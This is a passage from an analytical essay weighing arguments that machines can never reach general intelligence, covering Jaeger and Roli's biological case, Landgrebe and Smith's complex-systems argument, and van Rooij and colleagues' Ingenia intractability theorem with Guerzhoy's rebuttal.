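An algorithm might find a use for an engine block that is on nobody's list, even if, as is plausible, nobody can list all the uses. A search needs a way to generate things to try and a way to tell whether they worked, and neither requires a list of the answers. For example, a robot controls its motors by sending them numbers, and a simple program can work through longer and longer sequences of those numbers. If the robot's body is capable of smashing a coconut against an engine block, some sequence will make it do so, without anyone having written the concept of "cracking" into the program.

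Such a search would be hopelessly slow, but that is only a practical barrier, and Roli and colleagues claim there is a barrier in principle. Their robot faces the same problem as Ashby's solver does when the only feedback is whether all 1,000 switches are right. A person in the same room would do better mainly because people already know that hard edges break shells. If having that knowledge means a robot's solution doesn't count as a discovery, the person's solution shouldn't count either.

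Learning programs have found uses for objects that nobody had listed. In 2019 researchers at OpenAI trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in a world of walls, boxes and ramps. The hiders learned to build shelters and lock the ramps away. The seekers then learned to climb onto a box and move it while standing on it, so they could reach a shelter and look over its wall. The researchers had not known that their simulated world allowed this.

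Roli and colleagues accept that programs surprise people, but say that everything in a simulation follows from rules that someone wrote, so box-surfing was implicit from the start. That reply does not work for programs that try things out in the physical world. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell of the University of Sussex described a program that evolved electronic circuits by rewiring real transistors and keeping the arrangements that came closest to producing a steady oscillation. One circuit that scored well was a radio rather than an oscillator. It picked up signals from nearby computers, using tracks on the circuit board as an aerial. To find this circuit, the program needed only to vary the wiring and measure the output. It contained no description of radio waves or aerials, and nobody had listed "aerial" among the uses of a circuit board.

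If "implicit" covers every physical effect of every arrangement a program can try, then limiting the program to what is implicit in its instructions hardly restricts it. A defender could use the word this way to say that the radio was implicit in the instructions, since they allowed the wiring that produced it. In the same sense, an engine block's ability to crack coconuts is implicit in its shape and hardness, and people need nothing more than that to discover it.

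A better reply is that people set the goal. Bird and Layzell chose to reward oscillation, just as OpenAI chose to reward hiding and seeking. Roli and colleagues argue that in machine learning generally, designers decide what counts as improvement and the program cannot choose its own task. That is true of both examples, but it changes the claim from "no algorithm can find a new use" to "no algorithm can have a goal of its own". Jaeger's later work is largely about the second.

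### Organisms that make themselves

*Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) lists three differences between organisms and algorithms. Organisms make and maintain themselves, so they have a goal that nobody gave them, staying alive. Their equivalents of hardware and software are inseparable, whereas engineers keep the two apart so that any computer can run any program. Organisms also live in what Jaeger calls a "large world", where information is scarce and ambiguous and most problems are ill-defined. Chess is a small world because its rules settle exactly which moves are legal, even though the number of possible games is astronomical.

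Jaeger's *The Cyborg Myth*, the text of a talk from February 2026, illustrates self-making with three processes in a living cell. Enzymes, proteins that speed up chemical reactions, help build new protein chains. The chains fold into the right shapes only if the acidity and salt levels inside the cell are right. Proteins in the cell's membrane maintain those conditions by controlling what goes in and out. The enzymes and membrane proteins are themselves products of chain-building and folding, so each process depends on the others. A computer, by contrast, is made in a factory. Jaeger says that if the computer's software ran the factory, something would still have to make the factory's machines, and so on without end.

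However, this regress partly applies to cells too. Every cell alive today got its first enzymes and membrane from a parent cell, in a chain that goes back to the origin of life. If people started a factory that then kept itself supplied with parts, it would have a similar history. No one has built such a factory, but the regress does not prove it impossible.

Jaeger connects self-making to intelligence through relevance. Because an organism has to work to stay alive, some things are good for it and others are bad. In *Naturalizing relevance realization*, Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) argue that an organism has to pick out which features of its surroundings matter before it can solve a problem. An algorithm that tried to do this by searching would first need to know which features to search among. That is another problem of relevance, and so on forever. They conclude that picking out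 what matters is not a computational process. A review of the paper objects that they consider only classical computation and ignore less conventional ways of processing information.

The regress has to stop somewhere for organisms too. In the July interview *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (Brain Inspired, 2026), Jaeger says it stops with innate behaviour, a store of "trial and error and pointless deaths" that lets animals quickly recognise what is important in their surroundings. If a history of trial and error can stop the regress for a bacterium, it is hard to see why training, which is also a history of trial and error, could not stop it for a program. Jaeger would say that the program still does not care about the result. That may be so, but a program can pick out what matters for a task without caring.

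This argument rests on a result by the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen. Roli and colleagues report that Rosen proved that a self-making system "has no largest model". They say computers can simulate much or even most of what an organism does, and modellers can always extend a model to cover behaviour it missed, but no model will ever cover everything the organism might do. This resembles Lucas's view that machines can simulate any given piece of mind-like behaviour but not all of them together. Both are weak as arguments about AI, because a machine could have general intelligence without duplicating everything a particular organism might ever do.

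Other biologists doubt that the line between organisms and machines is so sharp. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), who work in the same tradition as Jaeger and also build on Rosen's ideas, break agency down in *A Matter of Time* into conditions that experiments could test, such as whether a system regenerates its own working parts and whether it anticipates changes in its surroundings. They deny that having purposes of its own is enough to separate every organism from every possible machine. The biologist Michael Levin, in *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)*, writes that formal models do not capture everything that life, computers and materials can do. The evolved radio is a good example in a machine, since its circuit diagram would have left out the signals from nearby computers.

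### Why evolution is no counterexample for these authors

Evolution is a possible counterexample to the biological argument. If natural selection is an algorithm, an algorithm has already done what Roli and colleagues say no algorithm can do.

Jaeger and colleagues deny that evolution is an algorithm. They argue that organisms create new possibilities as they act, so evolution does not search an enormous but fixed space of possible organisms, as is usually supposed. Kauffman calls the things that could happen next, given the present state of the world, "the adjacent possible". Each new organism or behaviour changes the adjacent possible, so nobody could have listed every possibility at the start. Kauffman links this to the claim that the universe is non-ergodic, which means that an average over one long history need not match the average over many possible histories. Only a minute fraction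 of what is possible has had time to happen, so the past is a poor guide to what could happen.

These authors can therefore accept that evolution made human intelligence without accepting that a computer could have it. Jaeger insists that living things obey all the known laws of physics, but denies that they are mechanisms, meaning systems whose parts interact according to fixed rules. This undermines Chalmers's claim that evolution worked "mechanically and nonmiraculously". These authors agree that it was nonmiraculous, but not that it was mechanical.

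Their evidence comes from artificial life, a field in which researchers try to evolve digital organisms inside computers. In the program Avida, organisms copy themselves, mutate and compete, and some have become parasites on others. Roli and colleagues say that such simulations always level off in complexity and have never produced anything that was not implicit in how people set them up. The levelling off is a real problem, and their theory would explain it. But complexity would also level off if the simulated worlds were too small and poor in detail, since an organism in Avida has far less around it to exploit than a bacterium in a pond.

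Even if evolution is not an algorithm, an algorithm might still match its results. People may be unable to list all the possibilities open to a population of bacteria, or all the uses of a circuit board, but the same unlisted possibilities are open to a program that interacts with the physical world. Ruling out such a program would require identifying something evolution does that no computable process could do or imitate closely enough. The argument shows at most that nobody can predict everything evolution will do.

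### What machines would have to fail at

In the Brain Inspired interview, Jaeger says that his case rests on logic and on how computers are designed, and he does not think the question is a matter for experiment. Yet the biological argument has far more checkable consequences than Lucas's. If it is right, no computer-controlled robot should be able to improvise with unfamiliar objects as people do, and artificial evolution should always level off. Jaeger also predicts that if anyone ever creates AGI, it will come out of a biological laboratory. He thinks people might one day build a device with real judgement, but only if its design is radically different from that of today's computers.

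Roli and colleagues extend the claim to mathematics, where they say that discovery depends on insights that are not algorithmic. That claim looks weak now that AI systems have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Roli and colleagues also describe a riddle that looks like algebra but can be solved simply by counting the closed loops in the printed digits. They argue that an algorithm cannot make that change of perspective, so new riddles of this kind would be an easy way to test their argument.

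A fair test of improvisation would give a robot objects and tasks that its designers had never seen, and compare it with people who had not seen them either. The judges would have to decide beforehand what counts as a new use, because if they could dismiss any success afterwards as implicit in the training, no result could count against the theory.

The paper also considers the objection that nobody may be able to tell a sophisticated imitation of agency from the real thing. It answers that its account of agency explains more about living things, including how they maintain and repair themselves. That is a good reason for biologists to be interested in the account, but an imitation that could learn and solve problems as widely as a person would still have general intelligence. Jaeger nearly concedes this in the interview, saying that if intelligence is only problem solving, "we see plenty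 of intelligent behavior in current AI".

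## The argument that the brain is too complex to model

Even if everything the brain does is computable, people may never find out what to compute. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith (2025), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue that for this reason no machine will ever match human intelligence. Landgrebe, who trained in medicine and biochemistry, founded a German AI company, and Smith is a philosopher at the University at Buffalo. Their book first came out in 2022, and they defended it again in October 2026 in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026). Their argument has five steps:

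1. A computer can only execute algorithms, and every algorithm implements a mathematical model.
2. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain in software, which requires a model that predicts the brain's behaviour.
3. The brain is a complex system.
4. Nobody can build an adequate mathematical model of a complex system.
5. Therefore no computer will ever have general intelligence.

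An "adequate" model need not be exact, but its errors must be too small to matter for the job it has to do.

Landgrebe and Smith (2019), in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, had already applied this reasoning to conversation. They argued that nobody can model human dialogue mathematically, so no program can emulate it, and a machine that cannot emulate it cannot have general intelligence. One of their examples is the right length for a pause, which depends on whether the speakers are at a cocktail party or a memorial dinner, on their social standing, and on whether one of them has just looked at a phone.

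Chatbots that converse fluently on almost any subject have since weakened the example. Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, answer that machines can only partially emulate the mind, just as a forecast only partially emulates the weather. But a partial emulation can be good enough, as forecasts often are, so Landgrebe and Smith also have to show that none could be good enough for general intelligence.

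They call their position "nomological monism" and describe it as a version of strict materialism. In their view, a physical system produces the mind, but mathematics cannot capture that system. Their argument does not depend on a soul or on the kind of undiscovered physics Penrose hoped for.

### What makes a system complex

Landgrebe and Smith contrast complex systems with what they call logic systems, whose behaviour people can predict from equations. Most machines are logic systems. The philosopher Jonathan Simon summarises the seven properties of a complex system in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)* (2023):

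| Property | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Evolutionary character | Parts come and go, and new kinds of part can appear |
| Element-dependent interactions | Different kinds of part affect one another in different ways, and a part's role can change |
| Force overlay | All four basic physical forces act at once |
| Non-ergodicity | Averages over the system's possible states do not predict the path it will take |
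| Drivenness | A supply of energy keeps the system from settling into equilibrium |
| Context dependence | The boundary between the system and its surroundings keeps shifting |
| Chaos | Small differences at the start can become large ones later |

Living things generally have all seven. Fjelland (2024), in *Computers will not acquire general intelligence*, accepts the argument and repeats the book's example of an archaeon, a single-celled microbe. More than 100,000 biomolecules interact inside it, and nobody can write a mathematical model of the whole cell. Simon is less sure that the brain belongs on the list, because researchers still disagree about how chaotic a healthy brain is.

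### When averages mislead

Landgrebe and Smith put most weight on non-ergodicity, which they explain with a gamble from Ole Peters, who studies its role in economics. Suppose that many players start with £100 each and toss a fair coin every round. Heads multiplies a player's money by 1.5, and tails multiplies it by 0.6. Averaged over all the players, wealth grows by 5 per cent a round:

½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05

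But anyone who plays for a long time gets roughly as many tails as heads. One of each multiplies the player's money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so the typical change per round is

√0.9 ≈ 0.949

which is a loss of about 5 per cent. After two rounds, the four equally likely results are £225, £90, £90 and £36. They average £110.25, although three of the four are losses. After 100 rounds the expected average is more than £13,000, while a player who has thrown 50 heads and 50 tails has about 52p. A small number of enormous winners pull the average up.

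The gamble shows that averages can mislead, but it is also very easy to model. Its rules fit in one sentence, and a short program can simulate any number of players. Non-ergodicity alone therefore does not make a system impossible to model mathematically. Landgrebe and Smith admit that the example does not generalise to real complex systems, which they say lack its regularity. Their argument also depends on the claim that human behaviour has too few recurring patterns for a model to capture.

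That claim is doubtful, since much of what people do is routine. Krinkin (2024), in *Back to Evolutionary Intelligence*, agrees with Landgrebe and Smith that nobody can build an isolated machine with general intelligence, and proposes hybrids of people and machines instead. But he says they are wrong to equate dialogue with intelligence, because people in familiar situations often talk like "social automatons".

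### From the gamble to machine learning

A machine-learning program adjusts itself to reduce its average error on a set of training examples. Landgrebe and Smith write this average as

R̂ = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where n is the number of examples, f(xᵢ) is the program's answer to example i, yᵢ is the right answer, and ℓ measures how far apart the two are. Developers hope that a low average here means few errors later. The theory behind machine learning supports that hope only if later cases come from the same distribution as the training examples, meaning the same overall mix of situations. Landgrebe and Smith argue that this condition always fails for human behaviour, because people and their surroundings keep producing situations that earlier data did not contain. A program could therefore do very well in training and testing and still fail afterwards.

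They are right that the guarantee no longer holds, but a program can work well without a guarantee. Non-ergodicity also does not imply a gap between training data and later data. The odds in the gamble never change, so a program that had studied the first thousand rounds would be as well prepared as anyone for the next thousand. Learners do badly when the rules change, especially if nothing in the past hinted at how they would change.

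A program can even learn to adapt from some non-ergodic data. For example, a network might be trained on sequences of coin tosses, where each sequence comes from a single coin and the coins are biased to different degrees. The average over one long sequence differs from the average over all the coins, so the process is non-ergodic. According to *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (2025), to predict such sequences well, a network must learn to use the earlier tosses to predict the later ones. When the training data include many coins, its error keeps falling over the course of a sequence. The network was trained on similar coins, whereas Landgrebe and Smith are concerned with situations that have no precedent. Still, the example shows that the fact that data are non-ergodic does not by itself prevent a machine from learning from them.

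### Their answer to the argument from physics

Deutsch argues that a computer could simulate a brain because a brain is a physical system. Landgrebe and Smith reply that his principle is a conjecture, and that physics offers only incomplete models of nature. Their more important objection is that a simulation needs equations and a starting state. In quantum mechanics, the operator

U(t) = e^(−iHt/ħ)

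turns the state of an isolated system at the start into its state after time t. H, the Hamiltonian, describes the system's energy, including how its parts interact. To use this formula for a brain, someone would have to write down H and measure the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles. They would also have to include the surroundings, with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. Nobody can do this. Landgrebe and Smith do not claim that a complex system's behaviour would be uncomputable if its equations and starting state were known.

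This is a strong objection to copying a particular brain particle by particle. It does not affect Deutsch's conclusion that a program with general intelligence exists, and Landgrebe and Smith say that "in-principle simulability" is compatible with their position. They therefore describe a barrier in practice, even though "mathematically impossible" sounds like a barrier in principle.

They add that even an exact simulation of one brain would follow only one path of a non-ergodic system and could not predict an open environment. But the same is true of a living person. A simulation that dealt with surprises as well as that person does would have general intelligence.

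Landgrebe and Smith make a similar argument about neural networks. Theorems from 1989 show that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs. Landgrebe and Smith accept that networks therefore have enough capacity, but object that the theorems do not show that training will find the right settings, or that intelligent behaviour is a fixed function in the first place. Both objections are correct, but they only remove one argument for machine intelligence.

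### Impossible, or only unknown?

Landgrebe and Smith argue in their book that the obstacle lies in mathematics itself, and they compare it to the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given program will ever stop. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), the computer scientist William Rapaport, a colleague of Smith's at Buffalo, disputes the comparison. The halting proof supposes that a solution exists and derives a contradiction. Landgrebe and Smith have no such proof. They go through the known kinds of mathematical model and argue that none can handle a complex system, which would show at most that nobody yet knows how to model one.

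They argue that future mathematics will not solve the problem because the necessary discovery would have to go further than the invention of calculus, and they cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having dismissed the possibility of such a revolution. Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority, and notes that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus either. He also rejects their comparison of AGI with a perpetual motion machine, because such a machine would violate well-established physical laws and no known law rules out AGI.

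Rapaport doubts that a machine would need such a complete model. Every model leaves something out, and people often act on incomplete knowledge. A hot-air balloon pilot, for example, does not need to track the atoms in the gas. He compares Landgrebe and Smith's reasoning to an argument that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough.

They answer that they never asked for perfection. In their view, mathematics cannot model even a parrot that masters a new situation without trial and error, and people have no idea how to emulate one at any level of exactness. That may be true, but a gap in methods would also leave people with no idea how to do it.

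### A copy of a brain, or another mind

In *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, Simon (2024) grants for the sake of argument that some complex systems are impossible to model adequately, but distinguishes copying a particular thing from making another of the same kind. Forecasters cannot predict days ahead exactly which houses a hurricane will hit, but they can simulate a hurricane that behaves as hurricanes generally do. Similarly, it may be impossible to write a program that would make every choice a particular person would. General intelligence doesn't require that, since no person makes every choice another would.

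Simon's other comparison is with the SP-1200, a 1980s drum machine that people made music with even though it could not reproduce the fine timing of a human drummer. Someone who denied that it was music would have to explain why the missing timing was essential. Landgrebe and Smith likewise have to explain which unmodellable feature of the brain is essential to intelligence. They point out that drugs and illnesses that disturb only part of the brain's workings can impair thinking. That is evidence that human thought depends on those workings, but a machine might think in some other way.

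The book also contains a shorter argument that anything that runs on a computer is a logic system and so can only model a logic system. Simon replies that this confuses what a model is with what it represents, and that programs can themselves be complex. In the Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on and off according to a few simple rules, but people generally have to run the program to find out what a pattern will do. The training of a neural network can also be non-ergodic, because a network can get stuck in one of many possible solutions.

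### Intelligence without a model of the brain

The weakest step in the argument is the second, that engineers can only get human-level intelligence by emulating a brain. This step seems more plausible than it is because "model" has two meanings. If a model is any mathematical procedure, computers run only models, but one of those procedures could be intelligent without describing a brain. If a model is a description of a brain, computers also run programs that aren't models, such as a chess program that can beat a grandmaster without describing the grandmaster's neurons.

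Evolution is the clearest counterexample, because it produced brains without modelling anything. Schulz and Hastings (2024) make this point in *What is a machine?*, although they agree that digital computers cannot reproduce every aspect of human intelligence. They imagine machines that copy themselves, mutate and compete until some become intelligent, without anyone needing to predict how the later generations would work. They consider this improbable and very slow, but even a remote possibility refutes the claim that it is impossible.

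Landgrebe and Smith reply that engineers cannot set up such a process, because nobody has a mathematical model of how evolution works. But this repeats the assumption in dispute, that people can only make what they can model. Bird and Layzell had no model of the radio that their program evolved. As Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023) remarks, "we build stuff we don't understand all the time". Likewise, developers of language models specify a network and a training procedure, then have to test the result to find out what it can do.

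### Whether people face the same shifting world

Landgrebe and Smith could give up the claim about emulating brains and rely only on the argument that the world keeps changing. Any machine, however engineers made it, would have to deal with situations that its training did not cover. But people have to do that too. Natural selection shaped the brain in past environments, and a person's own experience also comes from the past. Landgrebe and Smith say that the brain can nevertheless respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and they call this intelligence.

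Landgrebe and Smith are materialists, so they must hold that some physical process gives the brain this ability. A physical system shaped by the past can therefore cope with a future that differs from it. So the gap between past and future data cannot rule machines out, and they need another reason why a program could not cope as the brain does. Their reason is that nobody can model the brain, which returns them to the claim about emulation.

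Simon also questions how well people cope. No one can say whether it will rain on a given street a month from now, so a traveller packs both suntan lotion and an umbrella. Most investors fail to beat the stock market. If coping means doing as well as someone with an accurate model of the weather or the market, people do not cope. If it means getting by with rules of thumb, a computer can do that too.

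People keep learning all their lives, while a language model's internal settings usually stay fixed once its developers release it. This one difference does favour Landgrebe and Smith, because a system that cannot store new long-term memories will struggle to keep up with a changing world. However, nothing in the mathematics of complex systems requires a program to stop learning.

### A prediction about unfamiliar data

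Landgrebe and Smith argue that benchmark scores exaggerate what AI can do, but accept that a faulty test does not prove that AI lacks an ability. They predict that machines will fail better tests, which would use non-ergodic data that developers have never seen and that testers keep renewing, because machines cannot cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material". Tokens are the words and pieces of words that language models process.

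Taken literally, this prediction has already failed. Most long sentences are new sequences, and language models routinely respond to them sensibly. AI systems have also proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and they could not have copied the proofs from their training data because nobody had written them yet. Landgrebe and Smith themselves report that models still achieve measurable but more modest results on tests designed to keep the answers out of training.

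Landgrebe and Smith could reply that social life, unlike mathematics, has rules that change. A test of this reply would have machines do ordinary jobs for a year or more while customers, colleagues, prices and laws changed, alongside people who started with the same information. Because Landgrebe and Smith say that no machine will *ever* have general intelligence, a single system that kept up with people across a wide range of such jobs would refute them, even if nobody understood how it worked. Their case would be stronger if machines fell further behind people the longer they worked, and if more data, better memory and regular retraining did not narrow the gap.

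## The argument that learning human-level intelligence is intractable

Landgrebe and Smith think that engineers will fail because nobody can write down a model of the brain. Most AI developers instead train programs on examples of what people write and do. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, say they have proved that this approach cannot produce a human-like mind either. They grant that human thought is a form of computation, so they see no barrier in principle. But they claim there is one in practice, because creating human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable", meaning that the time and data it requires grow so fast with the size of the problem that nobody could supply them.

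### NP-hardness

Aaronson argues in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that how efficiently a computer can solve a problem matters to philosophy, not only whether it can. For example, a child with three crayons might have to colour a map so that no two neighbouring areas match. Each extra area triples the number of possible colourings. With 20 areas there are about 3.5 billion, which a computer testing a billion a second could try in about four seconds. With 50 areas, trying them all would take about 23 million years. Checking a finished colouring is much easier, since 50 areas have at most 1,225 pairs of neighbours.

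Computer scientists call a problem *tractable* if some method solves it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of its size n, such as n² or n³. These problems form the class P. The class NP contains problems for which a fast method can at least check a proposed answer, as with the map. A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for solving every problem in NP.

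To prove that a problem is NP-hard, computer scientists usually translate a problem already known to be NP-hard into it, a method called *reduction*. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of the child's parent, who has to fit meetings, shopping and dental appointments into a week. Suppose the parent can quickly turn any scheduling problem into a map, and the coloured map back into a schedule. If the child could colour every map quickly, the parent could solve every scheduling problem quickly. Such a translation exists, and scheduling is NP-hard, so map colouring must be NP-hard too.

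Most computer scientists believe that no fast methods exist for solving NP-hard problems, a conjecture written as P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a June post on the blog Computational Complexity, discusses whether AI might soon supply the proof.

If P ≠ NP, no fast method solves every case of an NP-hard problem, but many cases can still be easy. For example, if the child has two crayons instead of three, colouring one area determines the colours of its neighbours, and then of theirs. According to the same blog, AI and other advances already provide most of the benefits people would expect from P = NP, while secret codes remain unbreakable.

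### Learning to behave like a person

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like program from records of human behaviour. Each record pairs a situation, s, with something a person did in it, b. Both are strings of 0s and 1s, and n is the maximum length of a situation, so it measures how complicated situations can be. Ingenia can sample records repeatedly from their distribution, D, and has to find a program A, no more than K digits long, such that

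Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n)

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the set of those a person might show in situation s. The fraction is therefore the probability that a behaviour picked at random would pass as human. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and people might show 100 of them, the program has to do slightly better than 10 per cent. The margin ε(n) can shrink as situations get more complicated, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. Ingenia needs only a small probability of success, provided that this probability also shrinks no faster than that.

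Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem *AI-by-Learning*. They make the problem easier in other ways too. The records contain no errors, a suitable program definitely exists, and Ingenia can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. They reason that if the problem is intractable even under these conditions, real engineers must face a harder one.

Ingenia could try every program up to the maximum length. Each extra binary digit doubles the number of programs, so this soon becomes hopeless, even for a computer that tests a billion programs a second:

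| Length of program | Number of programs | Time to test them all |
|---|---|---|
| 20 digits | about 1 million | a thousandth of a second |
| 40 digits | about 1.1 trillion | 18 minutes |
| 60 digits | about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 37 years |
| 80 digits | about 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 38 million years |
| 100 digits | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 40 trillion years |

A hundred binary digits can store about twelve typed characters. Turing guessed that a program for the imitation game would need a billion binary digits, and the number of possible programs of that length has about 300 million decimal digits.

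But a problem can have a huge number of possible solutions and still be tractable. Ashby's solver needs only minutes when given feedback on each switch, and developers get similar feedback when a small change to a neural network reduces its errors. To show that AI-by-Learning is intractable, van Rooij and colleagues therefore have to rule out every shortcut, and they use a reduction to do it.

### The Ingenia theorem

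Their reduction starts from a problem called *Perfect-vs-Chance*. Someone receives samples that each consist of a string x, n digits long, and a single digit y. They also receive a number k and a promise that one of these two statements is true:

1. Some efficient program of length k or less always predicts y correctly from x.
2. No program of length k or less, however slow, predicts y correctly with a probability above ½ + 1/2^(nᶜ), where c is a fixed number between 0 and 1.

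The task is to say which statement is true. The extra term in the second statement is tiny for large n. If c is ½ and n is 10,000, it is 1/2¹⁰⁰, so "no better than a coin toss" is a fair summary. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling the two cases apart is NP-hard. A perfect program may exist without anyone being able to find it, and the data look random until someone does.

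Van Rooij and colleagues then argue by contradiction:

1. Suppose that some fast learning method, M, solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Give M the samples from a Perfect-vs-Chance problem, with x as the situation and y as the behaviour, and set K equal to k.
3. Run M many times, test each program it produces on fresh samples, and keep the best.
4. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

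If a perfect program exists, M should find at least one program that beats chance. If none exists, nothing M produces can pass the test. M would therefore provide a fast way to solve Perfect-vs-Chance, but that problem is intractable, so M cannot exist. Van Rooij and colleagues call this result the *Ingenia theorem*.

They conclude from it that any AI system built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind, and that however human it appears, it must go wrong in exponentially many situations. They say existing systems seem human-like only because people have not tested them rigorously enough. They also argue that building a mind in pieces, as Tooby suggested, would not help, because engineers who could quickly build the pieces and put them together would have a fast method for building the whole.

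They argue directly against the claim by some AI companies that AGI is inevitable, and they are right that nobody has a method guaranteed to produce it. But many things get built without such a guarantee, and it is much harder to show that failure is almost certain than to show that success is uncertain.

### Human behaviour, or any behaviour at all

The second step of the proof is flawed. M was supposed to learn from human behaviour, but the samples in a Perfect-vs-Chance problem can follow any pattern that a fast program could generate. A method could learn how people behave and still fail completely on those samples. Guerzhoy (2024) identified this flaw in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*. *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the theorem, published the criticism in 2026.

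To show that the proof must contain an error, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Nothing in the proof depends on the samples being human behaviour, so the same steps would show that no fast method can learn to label those photographs, but a neural network learned to do it well in 2012. The same reasoning would even imply that it is intractable to learn whether a picture's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is easy.

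The proof does work if AI-by-Learning requires a method that works for every distribution, and the appendix to the 2024 paper defines it that way. But then the problem isn't specific to people. The theorem is that no fast method can learn every pattern that a fast program could produce, which computer scientists had long accepted. Concluding from this that human behaviour is hard to learn is like concluding that a particular map is hard to colour because map colouring in general is NP-hard.

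This also undermines the argument that real engineers must face a harder problem than Ingenia's. Perfect data and a low pass mark make Ingenia's task easier than theirs, but having to learn every possible pattern makes it far harder. Nobody has shown that Ingenia's task is easier overall.

The formal pass mark is very low for real human behaviour. Suppose the situations are typed questions and the behaviours are strings of up to 100 characters. Almost all such strings are gibberish, so a random one has practically no chance of being something a person might reply. A program that always types "I don't know" would do much better than chance, because a person might give that reply to a fair share of questions. Yet van Rooij and colleagues conclude that today's AI systems fail to reach even this pass mark. It is hard to reach only when the behaviour can follow any pattern.

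The philosopher Jerry Fodor's argument about the *frame problem* raises a similar issue. Whenever something changes, a thinker has to work out which beliefs to update, and doing this perfectly in every case is intractable. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, points out that nobody claims people always solve the frame problem exactly. A machine that made mistakes about as often as people do would not have to solve it exactly either.

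### Inductive bias

No method can learn everything, so a successful learner has to suit the patterns it will encounter. *Inductive bias* is a learning system's built-in tendency to prefer some patterns over others that fit the same data.

Suppose a program has to predict whether a woman will take an umbrella, given only whether the day is wet, whether it is cold and whether it falls on a weekend. That makes eight kinds of day, and since the answer for each can be yes or no, there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. The program has data on every kind of day except cold weekends, and she took the umbrella on all the wet days and none of the dry ones. Four rules fit these data, one for each possible pair of predictions about wet cold weekends and dry cold weekends. A program with no preference among the four would have to guess what she does on a cold weekend.

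A program that prefers rules based on a single fact would choose "she takes it when it rains". This preference did not come from the data, and it could be wrong, for example if she never goes out on cold weekends. The "No Free Lunch" theorems show that, averaged over every possible pattern, no learner does better than any other. A bias therefore helps only if it suits the world the program works in.

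The network that succeeded on ImageNet had a bias suited to photographs. It was a *convolutional* network, which looks for the same small patterns, such as edges, in every part of a picture. This works because nearby points in a photograph tend to belong together, and a cat is still a cat wherever it appears in the picture.

Nobody knows which biases a machine would need to learn everything that people can. Engineers might never find them, which would be a gap in methods. To establish a barrier in practice, someone would have to show that no bias within engineers' reach suits human behaviour, and the Ingenia theorem does not address that.

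### How evolution managed it

Children seem to do what van Rooij and colleagues say is impossible. Within a few years they learn to behave like people, largely by watching and listening to them. A defender of the theorem could reply that evolution gave children brains suited to the task. But evolution would then have had to find those brains, and a 2020 paper by Mark Blokpoel and three of the same researchers argued that explaining the ability by evolution does not solve the problem. The 2024 paper cites that work as an example of how to test claims about what could evolve.

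Rich and colleagues begin with the problem of choosing the best action in any situation, which is intractable in general. Several theories hold that people manage because evolution gave them a mind that avoids the problem. According to one, the mind makes the best use of limited time and memory. Another says it relies on a toolbox of simple rules of thumb. A third, which Tooby helped to develop, says it consists entirely of specialised programs. Rich and colleagues ask how hard it would be to find a mind of each type that suits its environment. They require a mind C for which

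(1/|S|) Σ m(C(p(s)), s) ≥ v_min and cost(C) ≤ d_max

S is the set of situations the organism meets, and p(s) is how it perceives situation s. C turns that perception into one or more actions, and m scores how good they are in that situation, from 0 to 1. The average score must be at least v_min, which can be any number above zero, and the resources needed to run the mind must stay within a limit, d_max.

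They prove that this is NP-hard for all three types of mind. Their reduction starts from a puzzle called Exact Cover by 3-Sets, which is like being given a list of trios of people willing to work together and choosing trios so that everybody ends up in exactly one. By contrast, a mind that compares every possible action and picks the best would be easy to evolve, because one short program does this in any environment. But that program would take far too long to run. The hard computation therefore has to happen either during evolution or in the mind itself.

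Rich and colleagues add that evolution cannot escape these limits by being blind or random, because mutation, reproduction and selection are a randomised search, which faces the same limits as any other computation. Jaeger, who denies that evolution is an algorithm, would disagree. But if Rich and colleagues are right, evolution's success is strong evidence against the broad claim that creating human-level minds is intractable, because evolution created them under those limits.

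Their NP-hardness result does not explain away this success, because it also concerns the worst case. It implies that no process can reliably fit minds to every conceivable environment. Evolution only had to deal with the environments on Earth, and it had no minimum score to reach, because a variant could spread by leaving more offspring than its rivals. Rich and colleagues suspect that the world must be "friendly" to both evolution and thought, in that it tends to present tasks that they can solve. If so, engineers also work in a world that is friendly in this way.

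In the 2026 paper, Guerzhoy argues that if physical processes produced human-level minds, and producing them is intractable assuming P ≠ NP, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. The second is possible, because an observation selection effect would hide the failures on other planets. Guerzhoy finds it easier to doubt that P ≠ NP.

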